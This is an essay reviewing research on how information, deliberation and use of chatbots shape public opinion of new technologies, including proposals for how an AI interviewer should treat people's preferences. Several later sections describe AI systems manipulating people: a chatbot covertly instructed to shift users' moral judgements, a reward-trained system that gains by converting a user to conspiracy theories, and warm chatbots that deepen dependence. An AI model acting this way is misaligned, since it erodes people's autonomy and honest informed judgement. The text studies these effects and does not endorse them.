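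The information did not change the average score, but opinion split by cultural outlook, which the researchers measured with 30 questions about how society should work. Individualists dislike restraints on markets and private choice, while communitarians tend to see business as the pursuit of self-interest. Hierarchs defend established authority, and egalitarians resent inequality.

| Group | Definition only | Definition and balanced information |
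|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

Hierarchical individualists were slightly less favourable than egalitarian communitarians without the information but 0.24 points more favourable with it, so the gap moved by about a third of a point. Kahan and colleagues describe this as strong confirmation that people polarise along cultural lines, which seems too confident. The split between individualists and communitarians was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided one, and the split between hierarchs and egalitarians was not significant even on that test. The evidence that information did not raise approval overall is firmer,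 because an increase of more than about a tenth of a point would probably have shown up in a sample of this size.

### Why people who knew about nanotechnology liked it

Among people who read only the definition, 18% had previously heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology. Of these, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard less. The first group averaged 3.23 on the four-point scale, and the newcomers averaged 2.51. Newcomers who were given the information also averaged 2.51, though their average should have risen towards 3.23 if learning about nanotechnology made people like it.

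Kahan and colleagues concluded that selection had produced the earlier correlation, because people who already like new technology are the first to read about it. Selection similarly made robot owners in the invented town look as if they had changed their minds. In Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), Kahan said that pollsters had been "confusing cause with effect". People who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried than others about nuclear power, mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced their fear of mad cow disease, so something else about them must have made them less fearful in general.

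It is less clear what that something was. The researchers emphasise individualism, but they estimate that a white individualist had an 18% chance of having heard at least some of the news about nanotechnology, compared with 15% for a white communitarian. Among people who had read only the definition, individualists were no more favourable than communitarians. Sex is a better candidate, since men had heard more about nanotechnology and liked it more. But a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that sex explains less than a tenth of the gap in favourability between people who knew about nanotechnology and those who didn't. Most of the gap probably comes from something the survey didn't measure, such as enthusiasm for technology. The experiment also doesn't rule out that years of reading persuade people in a way that two paragraphs don't.

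### When information is a reason to change a verdict

Someone who reads for the first time that nanoparticles might damage people's lungs has a new reason to worry about them. Her neighbour may read the same paragraph and worry less, because he cares more about cheap energy. Both could be responding sensibly, in which case the split in the experiment would show only that people have different values.

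Kahan and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to believe an activity is safe if they admire it, and dangerous if they don't. On this account, a communitarian who distrusts industry will overestimate the chance of lung damage as well as care more about it. The survey asked only how the risks and benefits balanced out, so it couldn't distinguish between people thinking a harm was more likely and people caring more about it. It would have helped to ask people how likely they thought each harm was, and how bad it would be.

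News about a technology can also change people's moral views of what it might replace. In *The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs*, Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt (2024) found that telling consumers about a new synthetic alternative to meat reduced their moral concerns about conventional farming. They had expected the news to increase moral objections to meat production, because people who can easily give up meat have less reason to deny that something is wrong with it. However, participants they had nudged to think better of the alternative did report more concern for animal welfare.

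A meat substitute makes farm animals' suffering easier to avoid but provides no information about how the animals live. Some people would object more strongly to suffering that is easier to avoid, and it is hard to see why that would be a reason to object less. The average participant's moral view seems to have changed for some reason other than the merits of farming.

### The date of an invention

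Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, tested whether a technology's age affects people's opinion of it even when its properties stay the same. Their four studies included a total of 2,454 American adults recruited online. In the first, about 400 people read about aerogel, a very light material made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas. Aerogel is real but obscure, so the researchers could give people a false date for its invention. Half the participants read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and half read that it was invented 15 years after. All participants read that aerogel was now widely used, then rated its impact on society from −3 to 3.

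People who saw the earlier date gave ratings a quarter of a standard deviation higher, or about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale. Smiley and Fisher attribute the difference to status quo bias, since people tend to treat whatever existed before them as part of how the world works.

A later replication was inconclusive. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, used the same materials with 396 Americans. Those who saw the earlier date rated aerogel 1.15 on average, and those who saw the later date rated it 1.04. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the plausible range for the effect, −0.10 to 0.30 standard deviations, includes the original estimate of 0.25. Averaging the two studies gives an effect of about 0.17, give or take 0.14. Even that may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish a first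 study if it finds an effect.

About one in six of Wu's participants already knew of aerogel and may not have believed the date. Excluding them and people who misremembered whether the date came before or after their birth made little difference to the result. Both experimental groups thought well of aerogel on average, so if the date has an effect, it makes people slightly less enthusiastic about a new material rather than turning them against it.

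A more basic difficulty with the experiment is that the two dates were always thirty years apart. Participants who read the earlier date could reasonably think that any dangers of a widely used material had had thirty more years to emerge. That would give them a reason to trust it that their own date of birth would not. People do seem to trust old things for being old. According to One Thing Better's *This One Question Predicts How You Feel About New Technology*, Smiley and Fisher cite an earlier finding that people rate acupuncture more highly when they read that it is 2,000 years old rather than 200.

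Older participants saw earlier dates for aerogel, so a 70-year-old would have read about a much older material than a 20-year-old did. If people simply preferred older technologies, the older participants should have liked aerogel more. Wu found no such tendency, which counts against that explanation. But older people may be warier of technology in general, which would hide such a preference.

The other three studies covered more than 60 real technologies. Participants' age when a technology appeared strongly predicted their attitude to it. In Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?* (2022), Fisher says scepticism rose gradually the longer after a person's birth an invention appeared. He grants that the results for any single technology can be hard to interpret, since older people may, for example, be better placed to criticise the smartphone. He also sees some sense in the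 bias, because time filters out technologies that aren't worth keeping. Asbestos and leaded petrol have mostly gone, so a random old technology that is still in use may well be safer than a random new one. But this doesn't justify a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old judging the same device differently, because the device has been around for the same length of time in both cases.

### Growing up with a technology

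Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, surveyed 1,500 American adults in December 2019 to study how growing up with a technology affects people, which dates alone can't show. Participants saw a list of 24 technologies and social changes, from novels and jazz to vaping and online dating. They ticked the ones they had experienced growing up and the ones they thought were contributing to a decline in today's youth.

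People most often blamed social media for corrupting the young (73%), compared with 31% for television, 5% for radio and 1% for ballroom dancing, which a writer had warned parents about in 1843. They were less likely to blame things they had grown up with. Of those who grew up without social media, 74% blamed it, compared with 66% of those who grew up with it. For heavy metal, the figures were 17% and 10%.

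The main analysis compared each person's answers about things they had experienced with their answers about things they hadn't. This keeps general pessimism about young people, which is more common among older people, from distorting the result. It doesn't show how a person's views change over time, because each person was surveyed only once. On average, people were nine percentage points less likely to blame something they had grown up with.

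That figure doesn't allow for differences between the items. Hardly anyone over 50 grew up with social media, and nearly everyone grew up with radio, so some of the nine points may be there because people of all ages consider social media worse. When Protzko and Schooler took account of which item people were judging, the difference shrank from nine points to four, though they still describe the result as unchanged. Their headline figure, that people are 56% more likely to blame something they didn't grow up with, seems to match the larger estimate. With the smaller estimate, it would be about 20%.

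Even the four points may not be an effect of experience. Parents who think heavy metal is wicked keep it away from their children and also teach them to disapprove of it, so the children may grow up to blame it for reasons that have little to do with never hearing it. This problem is worse for another item on the list, not going to church. Protzko and Schooler acknowledge that their evidence is largely correlational and that early adopters are unusual people.

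Protzko and Schooler have one piece of experimental evidence. A random half of the participants listed what they had grown up with before saying what corrupts the young, and the other half answered in the opposite order. The link between experience and belief was stronger among those who had just recalled their childhoods, at five points against three. (According to the article's abstract, the reminder weakened the link, but the results show the reverse.) Protzko and Schooler take this as support for a causal effect, but it shows at most that recalling an experience affects the answer people give a minute later. Someone who has just ticked "television" may also hesitate to call it corrupting because that would reflect badly on them.

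A better test would use a technology that reached some places before others for reasons unrelated to what families there wanted, as Protzko and Schooler suggest. Researchers could then compare adults from the places that got it early with adults of the same age from elsewhere.

If experience does weaken the belief, the change could be partly justified. A woman who watched four hours of television a day as a child and turned out well has evidence her grandmother lacked that television doesn't always ruin children. But that evidence comes from one childhood, and she can't know how she would have turned out without television. Fisher grew up with television and never questioned it, but he told Nautilus that he would now swap those hours for being able to play the piano.

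### Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a sample of the public, give them time to read, argue and question experts, and then survey them again. The aim is to find out what people would think about an issue if they had a good chance to consider it. Participants get far more than two paragraphs of information, and they have to discuss it with people who disagree.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes a deliberation on AI glasses, which can film and interpret what the wearer sees. Meta, which sells such glasses, organised it with the lab in November 2025. The 319 American participants received briefing materials that set out arguments for and against each proposal and had been checked by an advisory committee. They met in small groups by video, where software managed the speaking queue and prompted quiet people to join in. Each group wrote questions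 for panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

| Statement | Support before | Support after | Oppose before | Oppose after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The glasses should always be watching and decide for themselves what to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| The glasses should work out what to capture but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| They should capture only what the wearer tells them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |
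| There should be no rules on using them in public | 35.8% | 24.3% | 47.9% | 64.5% |

Opposition to glasses that constantly film their surroundings rose by 18 points, while support fell by only two, so most of the new opponents must previously have been neutral or had no opinion. In discussion, participants objected that the glasses would film bystanders without their consent and that the recordings might leak. They approved of using the glasses to help blind and deaf people interpret their surroundings. Anyone can examine these reasons, unlike an objection based only on the technology having been invented after the person was born.

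Among the same people, the share who were positive about AI in their own lives rose from 38% to 47%. Learning about a technology can evidently move different verdicts in different directions. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the lab's 2023 poll on chatbots, in which Americans also became somewhat more positive about AI, although more of them came to believe that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data. Deliberation can also turn a yes or no into a verdict with conditions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that Americans and Indians were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial matters, but were open to it if a person had to approve the final step.

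In the chatbot poll of 1,545 people in four countries, chatbot users and non-users generally moved towards each other, though Kahan and colleagues might have expected these discussions to drive people apart. Perhaps hearing the other side in person works differently from reading alone. But the groups aren't comparable to Kahan's, since chatbot users and non-users may not have differed much in their basic values.

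Participants learned less than these changes might suggest. The share who could define an AI "hallucination", a confident falsehood from a language model, rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say afterwards what kind of data such models use, hardly more than before. These gaps in knowledge may not matter much for judging whether glasses should film strangers.

Deliberative polls question the same people twice, and those people may want to look as if they have learned something. Kahan and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this weakness. The lab also surveyed a control group that didn't deliberate, but its report on the glasses doesn't give that group's later answers. Selection is a problem too. Interviewers questioned 4,082 people for the American part of the 2023 poll. A third expressed interest, and 393 took part. Weighting can make such a group match the population in age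 and education, but not in willingness to discuss chatbots for a weekend.

The share of Americans in the 2023 poll who had tried ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys, so experience with AI, and not only information, may have caused some of the shift. It is also unclear how long the shift lasted. At the end of the 2023 poll, 54% of the American participants were positive about AI in their lives. A new sample in 2025 began at 38%, and even after deliberating it was less positive than the 2023 sample had been at the start.

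Participants in the glasses poll also judged the same proposals in an imagined future ten years away, when AI glasses were common. Many thought the technology would be better by then, but after deliberating, 71% still opposed glasses that were always watching, almost the same share as for the present day. Yudkowsky had warmed to a world without textbooks after imagining it for a while, but these participants didn't warm to the glasses. People who actually live among the glasses for ten years might warm to them, and if Smiley and Fisher are right, those born later will find them even more acceptable.

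## What using AI does to people's opinions and values

Participants in the poll on AI glasses had to judge them from briefing materials and discussion. The effect of chatbots on opinions is easier to study because so many people already use them. Gottfried and colleagues found that about a quarter of American adults use one every day. Researchers can track how people's opinions change as they use chatbots, though most of their studies last only a few weeks.

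### Concern rose before most people had used a chatbot

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the share of American adults who feel more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
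| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all the rise in concern happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became famous. Even in 2024 only a third of adults had used a chatbot, so much of the rise probably came from what people heard about AI, not from using it.

Chatbot use has since risen by 16 points, while concern has hardly changed. Suppose the new users were as likely as anyone else to be concerned in 2024, and using a chatbot reassured half of those who were. Concern would then have fallen by about four points if nobody else had changed their mind. The latest survey would probably have detected a fall that large, because it covered 3,488 people and had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). Either chatbots reassure fewer people than that, or other people became more worried at the same time.

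The wording of a question affects these figures. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can, but that more Americans were negative about AI than positive in all five. Opinion in other countries is more mixed, though Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found pessimism about jobs and inequality across 37 countries.

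Concern about AI is still rising among young Americans, who worry about losing jobs to it (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). They are also the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally (McClain, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Since 2022, they have become more pessimistic about whether AI in medicine will improve patients' health (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*).

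Using AI could increase some of these worries. A young programmer who learns from using a chatbot that it can do most of her work may become more afraid of AI because it is so useful to her.

### People with more experience of AI accept more of it

Before chatbots became common, people who were familiar with AI tended to be more favourable to it. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 Americans in 2018 and 1,000 in 2020 about four uses of AI. In 2020, people who scored high on a scale of experience and knowledge were 9% more supportive of self-driving vehicles than people who scored low, 10% more supportive of AI surgery and 6% more supportive of AI cyber defence, but no more supportive of AI weapons. Experience mattered more than knowledge. People who answered questions about machine learning correctly were no more supportive than others, although the questions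 may have been too hard to be a good test.

Horowitz and colleagues also concluded that familiarity with a task can make people less willing to hand it over to AI. More than 60% of people who had used ride-hailing apps, and so were used to letting a stranger drive, supported self-driving vehicles, compared with 42% of those who had never used one. But app users may simply be keener on new technology. Comparing people with and without a driving licence is a more direct test, and the difference there could easily be due to chance. On a four-point scale of support, the 123 people without a licence averaged 2.52 and licence holders averaged 2.37.

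In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (2025), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues asked 589 Americans how acceptable they found various ways of using or treating AI, with each person rating a random 12 out of 100. Thanking an AI assistant was rated the most acceptable, and letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons the least. People with more experience of AI in general were more accepting, but the correlation was 0.22, so experience accounted for only about 5% of the variation between them. For nearly all 100 items, people who had experience of the item were also more accepting of it.

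Selection probably explains some of this. People choose whether to use AI for personal purposes, such as improving their writing, but they seldom choose whether organisations use it, as in automated customer service. Selection should therefore produce a higher correlation for personal uses, and the survey's typical correlation was 0.34 for those and 0.21 for organisational uses. The comparison is rough because the survey asked whether people did the personal things themselves, but only whether they had direct experience of the organisational ones. Selection may also contribute to the lower figure, since people who like AI may choose jobs where they encounter more of it.

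People with experience of an application also saw more benefit in it and thought it less risky, dishonest and unnatural. Together with views about accountability, these perceptions accounted for about 44% of the link between experience and acceptance. Experience can provide evidence that an application is safer or more useful than it seemed. It is harder to think of evidence that it is less unnatural, so the difference in perceived unnaturalness looks more like people getting used to it, as Kass feared they would with cloning.

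### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Randomised studies give better evidence that using AI changes what people want. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to a five-minute conversation with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a stranger. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had predicted, but people who talked to a stranger also found the stranger much less judgemental than they had feared. Some of the initial preference for AI therefore seems to have come from underestimating other people.

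Shi and colleagues then ran a longer experiment with OpenAI. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, the 981 people in the final sample said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them. They could say yes to both.

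| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Everyone in the experiment used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show what would have happened to people who spent the month without it. But those who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed, so talking about personal matters, rather than daily use alone, apparently caused the shift.

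The groups also differed before the experiment began, though Shi and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis. A bigger concern is that fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled ended up in the final sample. Many of the others had missed sessions or surveys, some perhaps because they disliked talking to a chatbot.

Participants were more likely to favour AI at the end of the experiment if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings. This correlation may not be causal, because people who already like confiding in a chatbot give it more feelings to validate. The experiment also recorded what people said they would do but didn't check whom they later turned to.

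*Tailored to you* also points to repeated use as a cause of change. Over five days, 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships, and some of the chatbots tailored their advice to the user. Repeated conversations had more effect than the tailoring on how competent, useful and close the AI seemed.

### Wanting AI more while liking it less

People can want to use something again without enjoying it much. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the desire to continue or repeat it. For example, a smoker may crave cigarettes more each year while enjoying them less.

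Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for a similar split in people who talked to AI. They made five versions of a language model by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity that makes it behave as if it wants a relationship with the user. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

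After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired a little of the warm versions and grown fonder of the cold ones. People's first reactions therefore overstated how much more they would enjoy the warm versions after a month. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when warmth is most appealing.

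Wanting, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. This sadness grew overall, and grew faster among people with warm versions. Those people also ended the study about six points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Yet the warm versions were no better than the cold ones for participants' emotional health or social connections.

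Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of people had come to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because about a quarter of people would have shown this combination if their liking and wanting had each drifted up or down at random. The difference between versions of the AI is more informative, because random drift should affect them all equally. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the combination. For people who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political ones with a cold version, the increase was one in every 11.

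Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI. Some of it may have been regret that the study was ending.

As with social media, a company that measured only how often its users came back could mistake wanting for liking.

### Fourteen months with chatbots

The one-year follow-up by Suh and colleagues covers a much longer period. In the original five-week experiment, 89 people had instructions to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while 60 others carried on as usual. The 114 people who answered again a year later had these average scores:

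| Measure | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Positive attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes to AI (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

Dependence on AI rose but stayed near the bottom of the scale, and only 41% of participants scored higher at the end than at the start. Positive and negative attitudes both weakened. Negative attitudes fell only slightly more than positive ones, so the balance of opinion hardly changed, and a poll of overall verdicts might not have detected the shift.

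The five weeks of assigned chatbot use don't seem to explain these changes. By August 2025, the people assigned to use chatbots didn't differ detectably from the others in dependence or attitudes, though a modest difference could go undetected in a group this small. The study also had no comparison group that avoided AI. Chatbots changed a lot in those 14 months, so participants may have been judging a different product by the end.

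### Conversations that shifted moral judgements

Using a chatbot can also change opinions that have nothing to do with technology. In a study by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, 53 young adults in Hong Kong used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5, and for a stricter view if they had rated it below 5.

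When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the acts discussed in neutral conversations hardly changed. Only 47 people returned for the follow-up, and only 26 of them had given a low enough rating for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

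The design makes the effect look more certain than it is. Anyone who gives an unusually high or low rating is likely to give one closer to the middle next time, even if nobody argues with them. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because they covered both high-rated and low-rated acts, so movements in opposite directions could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out this explanation. A simpler test would have been for the chatbot to argue for harsher judgements of acts that people already condemned.

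The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. So someone might call an act less immoral without wanting to treat the person who did it differently.

Participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The ratings don't quite show that, since people can notice someone arguing for a position and still like them. But participants had no way of knowing that the chatbot had chosen its side based on their answers.

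### When a technology can argue for itself

The effect of exposure is much harder to separate from the effect of persuasion with AI than with IVF or congestion charges. Supporters had to make the case for those, whereas a chatbot can answer objections to its own use. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is unhealthy to confide in one is using the technology and hearing arguments about it at the same time.

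None of these experiments had a chatbot openly argue that people should approve of AI. Kirk and colleagues came closest, because their warm versions talked as if they had feelings and experiences. After a month, people who had used these versions agreed more that AI seems conscious than people who had used the cold ones, by 11 points out of 100. They also agreed more that AI really is conscious, by about five points. Most participants still didn't believe that AI is conscious. The researchers measured belief that AI really is conscious only at the end, so the five-point gap could also mean that the cold versions made people more sceptical. In a separate group who had a single conversation, which version they used had no detectable effect on that belief a month later.

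Beliefs like these could affect how people think society should treat AI. Participants in Eriksson and colleagues' survey generally found it acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to continue existing, rating it 5.24 out of 7. That rating might fall if warm chatbots persuaded many people that AI is conscious, even though a model's claim to have feelings is poor evidence that it has any.

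Persuasion by a chatbot doesn't always make a verdict worse. Teng and colleagues cite research in which conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and *Tailored to you* cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. A chatbot could also tell its users about the harms of chatbots. If it gives them accurate facts and arguments they can check, their later verdict may be better informed than their first reaction.

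But the people who build chatbots also influence which arguments users hear, and they often profit when users approve. The happiness of visitors to Dougherty and colleagues' Mystery Closet would be much weaker evidence if the owner had spent a month telling each of them how good the closet was. An AI system that interviews people about their opinions of AI can create the same problem by influencing their answers as they talk.

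## How an AI system should weigh first reactions against informed ones

An AI system that interviews people about the future could act on what they first say or try to work out what they would say if they knew more. It could also follow rules for how interviewers should behave, as a good pollster does. AI researchers have proposed versions of all three, though mostly for personal assistants rather than interviewers.

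### Taking preferences as people state them

Developers usually train AI models on the preferences people express. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and say which is better. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. This method doesn't distinguish preferences people would keep if they knew more from those they would change.

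Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the people who rate answers seldom say what they want for themselves. They judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, much as they would mark an essay. Such ratings are good enough for a task like planning a trip, where people know roughly how they would trade cost against comfort. They reveal little about whether people would like to live in a society where most people confide in chatbots.

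A system trained to satisfy people may also gain by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Suppose developers train the system to maximise

$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$$

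where *a* is what the system does at step *t*, *θ* is Bob's state of mind at that step, *R* is the score that someone in that state of mind would give, and *H* is the number of steps. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because Bob still hates such things. Every later one scores 100. If leaving Bob alone scores nothing, two videos bring the total back to zero, three make it 100 and ten make it 800. The best strategy is therefore to convert him, and training can find that strategy without anyone having intended it.

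Scoring everything by Bob's first preferences would protect him here, but it can go wrong in other ways. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded his preferences, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to lose interest. Carroll and colleagues also adapt Derek Parfit's story of a man who most wants to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored outcomes by his first preference would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

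Scoring everything by the final verdict is even worse, because what Bob thought at the start then has no effect on the score. Making the system look only one step ahead doesn't help much either, because clickbait is rewarded immediately and the later loss of trust isn't counted.

An AI interviewer could face the same incentive as Bob's system. If a robot company rewarded the interviewer for the share of people who approved of home robots by the end of the conversation, training would favour whatever raised that share, whether accurate information or flattery.

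### Working out what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had matured further together. In his opening example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would fulfill his request without getting him what he wants.

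Most questions about the future are harder than Fred's, and Yudkowsky names three problems they can raise. "Spread" is uncertainty about what someone would come to want. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when a person would complain about getting a banana and also about not getting one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. If the distance is short, they would readily agree with the wish, but if it is long, they would find it incomprehensible.

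Yudkowsky wants the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" He gives the example of an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where people's wishes are too unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for them to decide.

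The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealise a person, and that they may produce different verdicts. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist it would convert has to decide whether a fully informed version of herself would have read it. She might call its effect brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards she would call it insight. The order in which she learns things could also matter, since someone who reads the Stoics at twenty may read everything else differently.

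Someone has to choose the procedure for idealising a person's attitudes. If they rely on her present attitudes, those may conflict or be mistaken. If they rely on her idealised attitudes, the choice is circular, like holding a vote under the best voting system to find out which voting system is best. The idealised person's endorsement of the procedure that produced her isn't enough, because a thoroughly brainwashed person would endorse the brainwashing too. Carlsmith allows that different procedures might mostly give the same results, and that people can decide to trust some more than others, but he doubts that any one has special authority.

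His objection is much weaker when the person can check the result. An AI can tell Fred which box holds the diamond and ask him again, and the informed verdict is then Fred's own. The problem arises when the AI announces what Fred would think without asking him. Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should accept Fred's answer if he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. He exempts the imagined superintelligence from this rule, but there seems to be little reason to extend the exemption to an AI interviewer that a company builds and sells.

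### Rules for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think informed preferences solve the problem only when people change their minds because they have learned something. Values can also drift, or adapt to an oppressive situation, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. They propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant, for example, doesn't pretend to know which option is better when a choice is hard. It helps the person choose with as much information as possible, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help them harm others.

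The idea suits interviewers because their role is clearer than an assistant's. A pollster who talks respondents into approving of something has done the job badly, even if the respondents are pleased afterwards. An AI interviewer trained to meet that standard would gain nothing from winning Bob over.

Manipulation is harder to define, because it can't be identified from the scores alone. Carroll and colleagues found that a different story with the same numbers can make the system's influence seem desirable. If the conspiracy videos were music lessons that Bob hated at first and later valued, many people would want the system to persist.

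An interviewer can't avoid influencing people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research in which people formed their preferences while answering. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the odds are the same. What they seem to prefer can also depend on whether researchers ask them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that AI developers should try to govern how their systems change preferences, since they can't leave preferences untouched. An interviewer should therefore measure and report its own influence.

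### Writing oneself into a future

The most ambitious recent attempt to give people something like experience in advance has them write stories about themselves. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that asks people about their lives and then writes the opening of a story in which a policy risk has come true for them. It also predicts how the event would affect them and sketches a plot. The person continues the story, and when they pause, the system suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

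The researchers ran two experiments with American adults. In the first, 1,007 people wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In the second, 894 people wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life. The writing took six or seven minutes.

Each experiment had two comparison groups, chosen at random. One read a ready-made story about the same issue. The other used the same writing system on an unrelated subject, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours. That checks whether the mere activity of writing with an AI made a difference. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about how close the risk felt to their own lives and how much they supported the relevant policy. The results below are in standard deviations:

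| Experiment and comparison group | Effect on closeness | Effect on policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellites, compared with reading a story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, compared with unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 means the average person who wrote about a satellite attack supported protection more strongly than about 70% of those who only read about one. That is a large change for seven minutes' work, although nobody checked whether it lasted.

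Writing made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but it changed opinions on satellites much more than on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest this is because people had firmer views on science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage. In the science experiment, policy support rose among people who knew little about the subject and hardly changed among the rest. First reactions to an unfamiliar technology are among the least settled opinions, so an AI interviewer would probably influence people most on the technologies they know least about.

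### Whether vividness informs or persuades

Some participants learned things that gave them a reason to change their minds. About a third of the people in the satellite experiment who gave a substantive answer when asked what had worked mentioned dependencies or vulnerabilities they hadn't noticed, such as their reliance on card payments. Someone who discovers that she couldn't buy food during an attack has a better idea of how bad an attack would be.

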